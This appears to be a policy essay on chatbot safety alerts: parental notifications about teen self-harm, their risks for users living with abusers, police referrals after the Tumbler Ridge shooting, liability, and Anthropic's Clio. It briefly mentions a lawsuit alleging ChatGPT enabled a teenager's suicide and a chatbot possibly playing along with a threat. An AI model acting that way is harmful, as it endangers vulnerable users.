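Lawrence's officials could sort good alerts from bad because they could read what the student had written. If Gaggle had sent them only a name and "possible self-harm", they would have had to ask each student and decide whether to believe the answer. Joel's mother has to do the same with him.

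The alerts the institute received did not give the time of the conversation, and the institute recommends adding it, along with other details. A time would help a parent connect the alert with a row at dinner or a night when the child seemed upset. It would reveal little else to most parents, though in Joel's case it might point to the evening of the break-up.

Missed cases are even harder to find, because an alert may not arrive for many reasons. Joel may be fine. His account may not have finished linking, or he may have been using a mode that the alerts don't cover. The detector may have missed his message, a reviewer may have dismissed the flag or not reached it yet, or the email may be in a spam folder. In every case, his mother sees only that no alert has arrived. The institute's testers saw the same thing, which is why they and OpenAI could disagree about what had gone wrong.

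OpenAI could settle much of that disagreement from its own records. For each test account, it could state when alerts became active, whether the detector flagged the conversation and what the reviewer decided. The children were invented and the institute already has the transcripts, so the company could disclose everything it did in response without revealing a real user's words. This makes test accounts an unusually good way to audit a private system.

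Such tests can't show how often the system fails real teenagers, who write differently from testers. They also take up reviewers' time, which might delay an alert about a real child, so auditors should run few of them. A company could give the test accounts special attention if it recognised them, so it should not know about them in advance.

### What a provider would have to publish

Companies cite their alerts when critics call their chatbots unsafe. Education Week (2025) quoted one company as objecting that the November 2025 assessment overlooked safeguards including "industry-leading parental notifications". Parents can't judge such a claim without figures on how well the alerts work.

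At the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI promised to "measure and publish what we are learning". It pointed to new tests for under-18s in its system cards, its published documents on model safety. Those tests measure how a model handles sensitive requests, so they can't show whether an alert reached a parent. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked in Engadget for the number of chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, the number of reviewers, and the average time they spend on each chat. Those figures would show whether reviewers are overloaded, but parents would also need other figures to decide how far to trust the alerts.

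| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Teenage accounts with a working link to a parent, and their share of all teenage accounts | Nobody else can trigger an alert |
| Flags, reviews and alerts, by type of concern | Shows how many conversations staff read for each alert they send |
| Time from the message to the alert, including the slowest 5% | An average can hide alerts that take three days |
| Share of alerts that later proved justified | Shows how much a parent should believe an alert |
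| Estimated share of real cases missed, with a margin of error | Shows how much reassurance a parent can take from silence |
| Results of unannounced outside tests | Checks the company's own figures |
| Dates of changes to thresholds, detectors and review rules | Separates a change in the system from a change in teenagers |

A provider could count most of these from its own logs. The share of justified alerts is harder to measure, because the provider has to follow up with families or have clinicians reread the conversations. Families who reply may not be typical, and a rereading shows only whether the alert was reasonable given the text.

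The share of missed cases is the most expensive figure to measure, and the most intrusive. Suppose one unflagged conversation in 1,000 contains a danger that the detector missed. Clinicians who read 600 at random would find none more than half the time, and they would have to read about 10,000 to find ten. They could read fewer by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, then adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling. But they would still need to read some conversations with very low scores, because a detector that doesn't recognize a teenager's slang or private code may score a desperate message as harmless.

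A provider should publish both the share of its alerts that were justified and the share of cases it missed, because it could improve either figure alone by changing how readily it alerts parents. Alerting them only in the most blatant cases would raise the share of justified alerts, while alerting them about almost everything would reduce the share of missed cases.

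## Whom can an alert harm?

An accurate, prompt alert can still leave the person it concerns worse off. Joel's mother loves him, and the worst she is likely to do is ask too many questions. But some teenagers and adults live with the person they are afraid of, and that person may receive the alert. When the recipient is dangerous, a correct alert can do more harm than a false one, and a better detector won't prevent that harm. The usual calculation for setting a threshold misses this because it counts every correct alert as a benefit.

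### What a recipient can work out

When Joel's mother reads "serious concern about self-harm" in an alert, she learns that he may have thought about hurting himself and that he told a chatbot instead of her. A narrower category is more useful but also more revealing. An alert about disordered eating helps a parent find the right clinic, but it also reveals why their daughter has been skipping dinner for months, which she may have wanted to explain herself.

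An alert that omits the time of the conversation can still reveal roughly when it happened. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, so if an alert arrives at 12.20 a.m., Joel was probably typing after 11.20. If his mother heard him arguing on the phone at eleven, she can guess what upset him. Faster alerts date the conversation more precisely. A series of alerts can also lead a parent to suspect a particular person. If a girl with separated parents triggers three alerts, each on a Sunday night after a weekend at her father's, her mother will suspect the father, rightly or wrongly.

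The alert also pressures Joel to explain himself. His mother will ask what is wrong, as she should. He can tell her about the boyfriend before he is ready. He can blame chemistry, in which case she may find him a tutor and think she has solved the problem. Or he can refuse to answer, and she will conclude that he is hiding something. The company has kept its promise not to share the conversation, but Joel may have to reveal the most private part of it himself. An alert could ease this pressure by advising parents to ask whether their child is safe tonight and leave the reasons for later.

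### A parent who is the danger

Maya, an invented 16-year-old, has a stepfather who hits her. She tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, and her account is linked to his. The alert he receives doesn't mention him, but he can guess that she talked about him. He might punish her, take her phone or insist on sitting beside her at the doctor's. If he makes her delete her conversations, she also loses a record of what he did.

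If Maya wrote about the violence, the reviewer knows that her stepfather is the wrong recipient, but OpenAI's system allows only one linked parent. If she wrote only that she wants to die, the reviewer has no way of knowing this. The research review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* lists as an open question whether chatbots can recognise when involving a parent might be unsafe.

Trouble at home is a common reason for turning to a chatbot. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI during a mental health crisis, found that conflict in a particular relationship was a prevalent trigger. Only four respondents (8%) described active suicidal thoughts, and conflict does not necessarily mean abuse. A teenager who has just shouted at her mother may still need her mother more than anyone else. But a company that always alerts the same relative will sometimes alert the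 person the user is in conflict with.

### A partner who insists on being the contact

Adults choose their own contact for ChatGPT's alerts, but someone who might harm them can influence that choice. Suppose that Claire, who is 34, has a husband who checks her phone. He suggested the feature and watched her enter his name, and the company's records show that she consented.

If an alert told Claire's contact that she had discussed suicide, he could show it to her sister as proof that Claire is unstable, produce it in a custody dispute, or use it to justify watching Claire more closely. The notice that ChatGPT shows Claire before the review might appear while he is holding her phone. She can remove him as her contact at any time, but he may check the settings.

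How often alerts harm people is unknown. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), an interview study of people with AI partners, offers the closest evidence. The most common worry, which 11 participants raised, was that other people, especially friends, relatives or colleagues, might see their conversations. Some feared unwanted contact or harassment more than embarrassment. These were fears about exposed conversations rather than experiences of alerts, but they suggest that many users would least want someone close to them to know.

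### What being watched does to people

Some of the best evidence on monitoring young people's writing comes from American schools, where the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, has repeatedly surveyed students, parents and teachers. In 2022, 13% of students at monitored schools said the software had outed them or an LGBTQ student they knew, revealing their sexuality or gender identity without their consent (Education Week, 2022). For its 2023 report, CDT polled 1,029 students in grades 9 to 12. According to PinkNews' *AI in schools puts LGBTQ+ students at risk, new study reveals* (2023), 29% of the LGBTQ students said that they or another student had been outed.

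These percentages show that outings are common enough for many students to know of one, but they don't measure how many students the software outed. If 130 students in a school of 1,000 heard about one outing, 13% of the school could truthfully answer yes. The two figures also don't show a rise, because the first covers all students and the second covers only LGBTQ students.

Another CDT comparison, which the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2022) reproduces, is more informative because both groups answered the same question. Among LGBTQ students, 31% said monitoring had led a police officer to contact them or someone they knew, compared with 19% of other students.

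Some of the harm comes from what schools do with the information. In the 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at monitored schools said the software had helped identify students for discipline, while only 54% said it had connected students with a counsellor, therapist or social worker. Alerts without content would probably out fewer students directly, but a school could still punish a student because of an alert. Education Week (2023) reported that the share of students who thought the benefits of monitoring outweighed its risks fell from 63% to 52% within a year, and the share of parents fell from 63% to 55%.

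People also censor themselves when they think someone is watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. Legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a quarter after Edward Snowden revealed mass government surveillance in 2013. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026), about Penney's new book, describes both short-term and long-term drops in views of privacy-sensitive material. Joel's situation is different because he would be worrying about his mother, who is far more likely than a government to act on what she learns about him. But part of him may want her to know.

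Nobody appears to have published an experiment that switches alerts on for some chatbot users and off for others, then compares what they confide. The nearest evidence is a survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Asked why they had turned to AI and not a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, worried that nobody would look after him while the respondent was in hospital. An alert to a relative would burden or worry someone, which most of these people were trying to avoid.

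The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot might respond to someone thinking about suicide. The researchers scored each person's preference for crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. The highest-risk group therefore had almost no preference on average. The question was hypothetical and didn't mention alerts to relatives, so the answers can't be used to estimate how many people would stop confiding.

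In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer estimated that about 75% of high-risk texters end the conversation when asked for details such as their surname or location, but stressed that this was only a guess. A chatbot company often has these details already, so it doesn't have to ask. A user who fears an alert would have to leave before writing anything that might trigger one.

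### How parents come to know things

Parents might accept that their children will confide less in a chatbot if alerts let the parents learn more overall. Whether alerts do so depends on how parents learn about their children's lives. Researchers long believed that close monitoring kept teenagers out of trouble, but most studies had measured monitoring by asking how much parents knew, not how they had found out.

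In a 2000 study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr compared three sources of parents' knowledge: what the child told them, what the parents asked, and rules requiring the child to report where they were going. What the child told them predicted parents' knowledge more strongly than either questions or rules.

Later researchers have qualified this finding. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, point out that only one item in the Swedish measure assessed teenagers' willingness to tell their parents things. Asking and telling may also reinforce each other. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* found that when parents in a given family asked more, their teenager told them more, and vice versa. But *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, which covered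 several countries, found that asking did not predict later disclosure after controlling for other parenting practices.

An alert prompts a parent to ask questions, and whether this helps depends on the family. According to *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, parents' questions can make matters worse for teenagers who already get on badly with their parents.

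Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, raise a different objection. They accept that parents learn mostly from what children tell them, but argue that monitoring can work without adding to parents' knowledge. A teenager whose parent could check their location may stay out of trouble even if the parent never looks. In the three studies they found, increased knowledge explained only 6% to 34% of monitoring's association with outcomes such as drug use and delinquency. This is a good argument for some kinds of monitoring, such as the kind that keeps a teenager away from a party where there are drugs. It is a poor argument for suicide alerts, because deterring Joel from writing that he wants to die hides the danger without preventing it.

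Monitoring doesn't necessarily harm teenagers either. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers surveyed 525 Dutch pairs of parents and adolescents for *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (2026). Nearly all the parents (99.6%) tracked their child's school performance, location or finances, and most of the adolescents accepted it. Parents who tracked more tended to be more overprotective, but their children were no more anxious. But a bank balance is much less private than a conversation about wanting to die, and a survey at one point in time can't show what tracking causes.

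Alerts work best when they add to what teenagers tell their parents, and they could backfire if they replace it. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that 35% to 43% of young people who have self-harmed or had suicidal thoughts never tell their parents. Suppose that 60 of 100 such teenagers would tell a parent. If alerts reached the parents of 20 of the other 40, parents would learn of more cases overall as long as fewer than 20 of the 60 stopped confiding. If unlinked accounts and missed cases meant that alerts reached the parents of only four, parents would learn of fewer cases overall if five teenagers stopped confiding.

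### The case for telling parents anyway

Some teenagers will not tell anyone about their suicidal thoughts, even if their parents wait patiently. *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) surveyed 154 American teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour and found that 28% had told no relative, friend or partner. The study left out 30 teenagers who had told everyone, and including them would lower the figure to about 23%. Those who had told nobody tended to have suicidal thoughts more often. They also tended to be closer to the person they usually confided in, so their silence did not mean they had nobody to turn to.

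A teenager's conversations with a chatbot may contain the only warning of suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents found his conversations with ChatGPT only afterwards. Their lawsuit alleges that the chatbot enabled his death. Parents in their position can fairly argue that a child who is furious about an alert is still alive, and that the family has years to repair the broken trust.

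Several child-safety groups take the same view. In ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026), the group's head, Larry Magid, says teenagers have a right to privacy but argues that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that an alert to a trusted adult is justified when someone could die if no one intervenes. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supports alerts about eating disorders because one of the most effective treatments relies on the family. She concedes that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem, but considers family treatment the best option available.

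The most direct evidence on alerts is fairly encouraging. Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 American parents who had received a suicide-risk alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. Of these parents, 32% had not known of any such risk before the alert. About 70% saw the alert within five minutes. Most told their child that they loved them, 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third took steps such as locking up dangerous items. 62% thought the alert had improved their relationship with their child, and 35% thought it made no difference.

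But about a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust in them. Nearly a third limited the child's use of their phone, which a teenager could easily take as a punishment for being suicidal. The researchers excluded parents who weren't worried by the alert and did not survey the children. More than half the parents had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves, which may have made them unusually understanding. Someone like Maya's stepfather would also be unlikely to report that he had made things worse.

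The risk to life is a strong reason to alert someone who can help. For most teenagers that person is a parent, so alerting a parent is a sensible default, but companies also need an alternative for teenagers whose parents are dangerous. Josh Golin of Fairplay also thinks parents should know, but he wants companies to test alerts on a smaller group first to find out whether teenagers end up better off.

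### What could make alerts safer

Telling the user first would give Joel a chance to go to his mother himself and Maya a chance to get out of the house. This doesn't have to slow the alert, because reviewers can read the conversation in the meantime, as they do for Trusted Contact. But the notice might push someone who is alone and suicidal to act sooner, and explaining alerts only at set-up instead would make some people hold back from the start.

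Letting the user choose the recipient helps most people, though not Claire. Teenagers might choose a 15-year-old friend who doesn't know what to do. Choices also go out of date, so a company could ask users privately every few months whether they still want the same contact.

Users also need a way to leave, but OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks their account, so Maya can't do so secretly. Dropping that notice would protect her, but it would also let Joel switch off the alerts without his mother knowing. A company could let teenagers pause alerts while the link still appeared active, but that would deceive every parent who relied on the link. Any teenager can also avoid the system by using another chatbot.

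Letting Maya name an adult outside the home, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help her more than any other change. Reviewers could alert the aunt instead of the stepfather if the conversation suggested danger at home. But an aunt who lives forty minutes away can't sit with Maya or lock the medicine cabinet, and she might phone the stepfather without realising the danger. Deciding who should approve the adult is also hard. The stepfather could refuse if a parent had to approve the choice, but if nobody had to, a man grooming a teenager online could persuade her to name him. The company would have to check the adult's identity and perhaps involve a school, which would take time and exclude some teenagers.

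Including the time of the conversation reveals little if the alert arrives within the hour, because the parent can already estimate the time. If the alert arrives three days late, the exact time could point to an event the parent would never have connected with the alert. But the parent also needs to know that the alert is late, and a rough time such as "Tuesday evening" would usually be enough. In Claire's case, even a rough time might help her husband work out which argument she had been writing about.

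Users could also add context to an alert. Joel might write, "I'm safe tonight, please don't ask me why yet," which would ease some of the pressure on him to explain. Maya could use the same box to warn the reviewer about her stepfather, so the company should let users address the reviewer separately from the recipient. Users may play down the danger, and waiting for them to write delays the alert. The company could limit the wait to ten minutes and let reviewers weigh what the user wrote without letting the user cancel the alert.

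Before any of this, the chatbot can encourage the user to tell someone. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* suggests asking, "Would you like to talk about this with someone you trust?" In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no such association. People already inclined to reach out may have drawn more suggestions to contact someone they knew, which could explain the result. The researchers propose that chatbots help users identify someone safe and draft a short message, without assuming that any particular relationship is safe. Joel would then decide whom to tell and what to say. He could also decline, so the company would still need an alert for when a reviewer believes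 his life is at risk.

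## When should a company tell the police?

Joel is a danger only to himself. When a user may be about to hurt someone else, the provider can also alert the police, which companies call a referral. Officers can question, search and detain people, so they are better placed than a parent or friend to prevent a killing. For the same reason, a false alarm to the police can do an innocent person far more harm than one to a parent or friend.

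### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's detector flagged a ChatGPT account, and reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that, from what OpenAI could see in June, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

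According to The Next Web (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the dispute, about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it.

The ban did little to protect anyone. It stopped one account from getting more help from ChatGPT, but it also showed the user that OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI then failed to recognise the same person on the second account. Nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for. OpenAI had not yet begun alerting parents about bans, so it had no routine step between banning a user and calling the police.

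### A looser standard

In the letter, O'Leary explains how OpenAI has loosened its criteria, but does not set out the old ones in full. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if they still see a risk of imminent violence. OpenAI made this change some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today, under the revised criteria.

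That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", which OpenAI kept when it described its standard again in April 2026. The attack was about eight months away when reviewers read the account. Either the conversations made violence look closer than it was, or OpenAI now uses "imminent" to mean something nearer to "serious". The broader meaning would be defensible, since a person can be dangerous without having picked a date, but OpenAI should then tell its users that this is what it means.

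The promise to refer that one account is also a weak test of the new criteria, because OpenAI already knew how the case had ended. In a better test, reviewers would assess a sample of accounts banned for violence in 2025 without knowing what the users did next, and OpenAI would count how many they would refer under the old and new criteria. It could publish both counts without revealing what users wrote.

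The looser standard will almost certainly produce more false alarms. Suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and that 20 of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. The results might look like this, though all the numbers are invented:

| Standard | Dangerous users referred | Other users referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
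| Target, means and timing must all appear | 8 of 20 | 40 | 17% |
| Any of them may be missing | 15 of 20 | 300 | 5% |

The change adds referrals of seven dangerous people and 260 harmless ones, or about 37 harmless people for each dangerous one. By the rule for setting thresholds, the change is worthwhile if a correct referral does more than 37 times as much good as a false one does harm.

The case for the looser standard depends heavily on what the police do with a referral. A prevented killing easily outweighs 37 awkward visits from a police officer, but a correct referral doesn't always prevent a killing. If the police stopped only one in ten of the attackers referred to them, there would be about 370 false referrals for each attack prevented, and some of those referrals would end in something worse than a visit.

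### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every five million of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not reveal which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to breaking down referrals by country.

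OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories to support this. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who, over almost two months, wrote to ChatGPT about what the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son. According to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), OpenAI reported the messages to the FBI, which notified the Brazilian authorities. Brazil's justice ministry passed the case to the state police, who arrested the man three days later, on 19 June. The police believed he meant to act before the 20th.

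The police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, and their cybercrime chief said the search corroborated everything the company had provided. The man denies that he intended to hurt his son, and his lawyer argues that he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. A court released him after 54 days because the investigation had taken too long, but ordered him to wear an electronic tag and banned him from contacting the boy or his mother. Prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September. Under Brazilian law, a crime normally begins only when someone starts to carry it out.

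In a Florida case, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details of the plan, including places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and he was sentenced to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

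A tactical police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg in April after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* reports that the FBI had alerted France, but does not specify whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI. The police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only questioned an AI. He had a psychiatric history, and the authorities hospitalised him against his will. He may well have needed treatment, but getting it through an armed arrest is frightening.

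These cases can't show how referrals usually turn out, because arrests make the news and police visits to harmless people, such as novelists, don't. The Brazilian and French cases show that the police may have little they can prosecute, so much of the benefit of a referral must come from interrupting a plan, warning a possible victim or getting someone into treatment. OpenAI could publish how often any of these happened only if police forces reported back.

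### Suicide, and other companies' rules

Meta makes far more referrals than OpenAI, but for a different danger. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, about 52 a day, over Facebook and Instagram posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide. First responders use these referrals to check on the person. Meta doesn't report how many of these people were in danger or what happened to them.

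Meta is now building a way to make such referrals from conversations with Meta AI, for adults as well as teenagers. This is a larger step than making referrals from posts, because someone who writes to a chatbot about suicide may have chosen it so that nobody else would see. Someone who posts about suicide has already told other people, and may hope that one of them will respond.

OpenAI's published standard for referrals covers harm to others. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month, it announced an exception for under-18s in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

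If Joel's mother slept through an alert, an officer at the door might save his life. But in many places armed police answer such calls, and American officers have killed people they were sent to check on. For Maya, whose stepfather hits her, a visit would at least bring in someone from outside the home. It would help her only if the officer spoke to her alone, and an officer told only "suicide risk" might not think to do that.

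Anthropic reported two conversations with Claude to the police within six weeks, one of them from a user accused of threatening its chief executive. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for either report. Without a published threshold, users can't know what would lead to a referral, and nobody can check whether the company treats threats to its chief executive the same way as threats to strangers.

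American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so companies can count these reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-exploitation reports for the first half of 2026. No comparable American law specifies when a chatbot company must report a threat of violence, so each company writes its own standard and decides which figures to release.

### Can a company be liable for staying silent?

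Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI in California in April 2026. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts seven family lawsuits that month, another thirty on 2 September, and one from British Columbia and the local school board on 21 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for the thirty September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

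British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a new school. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. It argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

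OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. When Sharma examined the filings in September, the company had not yet answered the accusations themselves.

OpenAI has acknowledged the flag, the review, the ban and the decision not to call the police. The claim that its leaders overruled their own reviewers comes from press reports and the lawsuits, and no court has tested it. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone, or whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February. Whether a call would have prevented the attack depends on what the police would have found and whether they could have kept acting on it for the eight months in between.

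The province's first claim draws on *Tarasoff*, so the province has to show that a chatbot company's relationship with its users is enough like a therapist's with a patient. California's 1985 limit on therapists' liability is another obstacle, because if the user never identified a victim, a court that held OpenAI liable could be holding a chatbot company to a stricter standard than a psychologist.

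The province also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. This claim describes what OpenAI did more naturally than the comparison with therapists, which it doesn't need. But it could have the perverse effect of making a company that promised to look for danger liable for missing it, when a company that promised nothing would be safer from this particular claim.

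OpenAI faces lawsuits both for reading conversations and for not acting on what it read. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users accuse the company of misleading them about privacy while people at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations. But failing to report one killer could lead to enormous damages, while someone who gets a needless police visit may never learn why it happened. If courts make companies liable for not reporting threats, the safest course for a company will often be to refer more people to the police.

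### The conversations become public

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat history, and OpenAI refused. The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, October 2026).

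On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled that most of the chat logs filed in the lawsuits should be public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes her reasons. OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and the press had already published many of the messages. Neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal the logs, and no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for limited redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives.

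OpenAI had also invoked the Stored Communications Act, the main American law on when online services may disclose users' messages. Corley found that the company had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act generally bars the services it covers from voluntarily handing over messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. If other judges agree with Corley, chatbot users may lack that protection, and the limits on voluntary referrals would come mostly from state law and the company's own promises.

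The public has a strong interest in these logs because they also contain ChatGPT's replies, which are a central issue in the lawsuits. Still, the user had told the chatbot that they were a minor with mental health problems, and strangers will soon be able to read those conversations. Even if a company promises not to show a conversation to a parent or an officer, a court may order it to.

### How much do the police need?

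A referral could contain as little as a name and a type of concern, or it could include excerpts from the conversation. The police could also ask a court to order the company to hand over everything.

| What the police get | What they can do with it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and type of concern | Check their own records and visit | The user's anonymity, and a suspicion of violence reaches the police |
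| Identity and excerpts | Judge the urgency, warn a target, ask for a warrant | The quoted passages, which may mislead out of context |
| Full conversation under a court order | Investigate intent and check the excerpts | Everything the user confided, including about other people |

The police need less information than a parent does in one respect, because they can look up whether a named person owns a gun, has a record of violence or is under a restraining order. But an officer who receives only a name and "possible violence" won't know whom to warn, or whether to go tonight or next week. The Brazilian police gave their case priority partly because they believed the man planned to kill his son before the 20th. With so little information, they might still have visited the farm, but perhaps not by the 19th.

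A referral without supporting details is also a poor basis for a search. American judges need facts that establish probable cause before they issue a warrant, and a company's unexplained opinion that someone is dangerous is not enough. Officers would have to find their own evidence or persuade the person to talk, which favours someone calm and deceptive over someone frightened and confused.

Excerpts solve most of these problems, but the company chooses what goes in them. According to Rijo, the Brazilian man's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police could not tell from the referral whether the chatbot had been playing along with a story or asking leading questions. Leaving out the replies also protects the company, since they may show that its product encouraged the user. A fair excerpt should include the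 replies before and after the threat.

When Apple planned in 2021 to check photos on iPhones for known images of child abuse, more than 90 organisations, in a civil-liberties campaign led by the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that governments would press Apple to search for other things once the system existed. Governments could put the same pressure on chatbot companies. A detector built to find planned murders could also be used to find illegal abortions or plans to protest, and OpenAI already makes referrals across borders.

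American constitutional law protects users less than many would expect. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so the police generally don't need a warrant to look at what a private company has already examined on its own initiative and chosen to hand over. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. By that reasoning, human review can weaken a user's legal protection even as it reduces false alarms, because the police can then read whatever the reviewer has read without a warrant.

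The Tumbler Ridge families complain instead that staying silent did little for the user's privacy, because strangers had already read the conversations, and left the people at risk no chance to protect themselves. Those people had not agreed to OpenAI's terms or weighed privacy against safety. This is a strong argument for telling the police that a risk exists, but a much weaker one for giving them the whole conversation.

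A two-step referral is probably best. The company would first send the user's identity, the threat in the user's own words, the surrounding replies, and anything about a target, weapon or date. It would leave out personal details such as a divorce, drinking or medical history unless they bore on the danger, and keep the full conversation in case the police needed it. American clinicians who report a patient's admission of a violent crime face a similar limit on what they can disclose.

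To read the rest, the police would have to convince a judge, who can often decide within hours in an urgent case. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, so this would not be a new procedure for the company. Going to a judge would also give the user a decision by someone who works for neither the company nor the police, which a detector or reviewer doesn't provide.

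## How can patterns be found when nobody reads the conversations?

A provider doesn't need names to learn which dangers are common among its users, or whether a new one has appeared. A referral to the police does name a person, and usually a reviewer has first read what that person wrote. Detectors are a poor tool for finding these patterns because each one finds only the kinds of danger its developers had in mind. In December 2024 Anthropic published an alternative called Clio, which sorts a large sample of conversations into groups and shows staff a short description of each group instead of the conversations.

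### From messages to a label

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a small language model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details, but to be specific about harmful subjects. Other questions can cover the language of the conversation or how concerning it is on a scale from 1 to 5.

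Here are three invented messages from students and the summaries the model might write:

| Message | Summary |
|---|---|
| "My flatmate Tom gave me two of his Ritalin and I've been up since Tuesday. Is a third OK before my interview in Leeds?" | The user asked whether to take more of a friend's ADHD medication after going without sleep. |
| "can u have adderall with coffee, its my cousins, finals tmrw" | The user asked about combining a relative's ADHD medication with caffeine before an exam. |
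| "Took a study pill a guy on my course sold me. Dr Hale's seminar is at 9 and my heart is racing" | The user reported a racing heart after taking an unprescribed stimulant to study. |

Next, Clio converts each summary into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, so summaries about similar things get similar numbers even if they use different words. K-means, a standard method, then sorts the summaries into groups. It picks provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The three students' summaries would probably end up in the same group.

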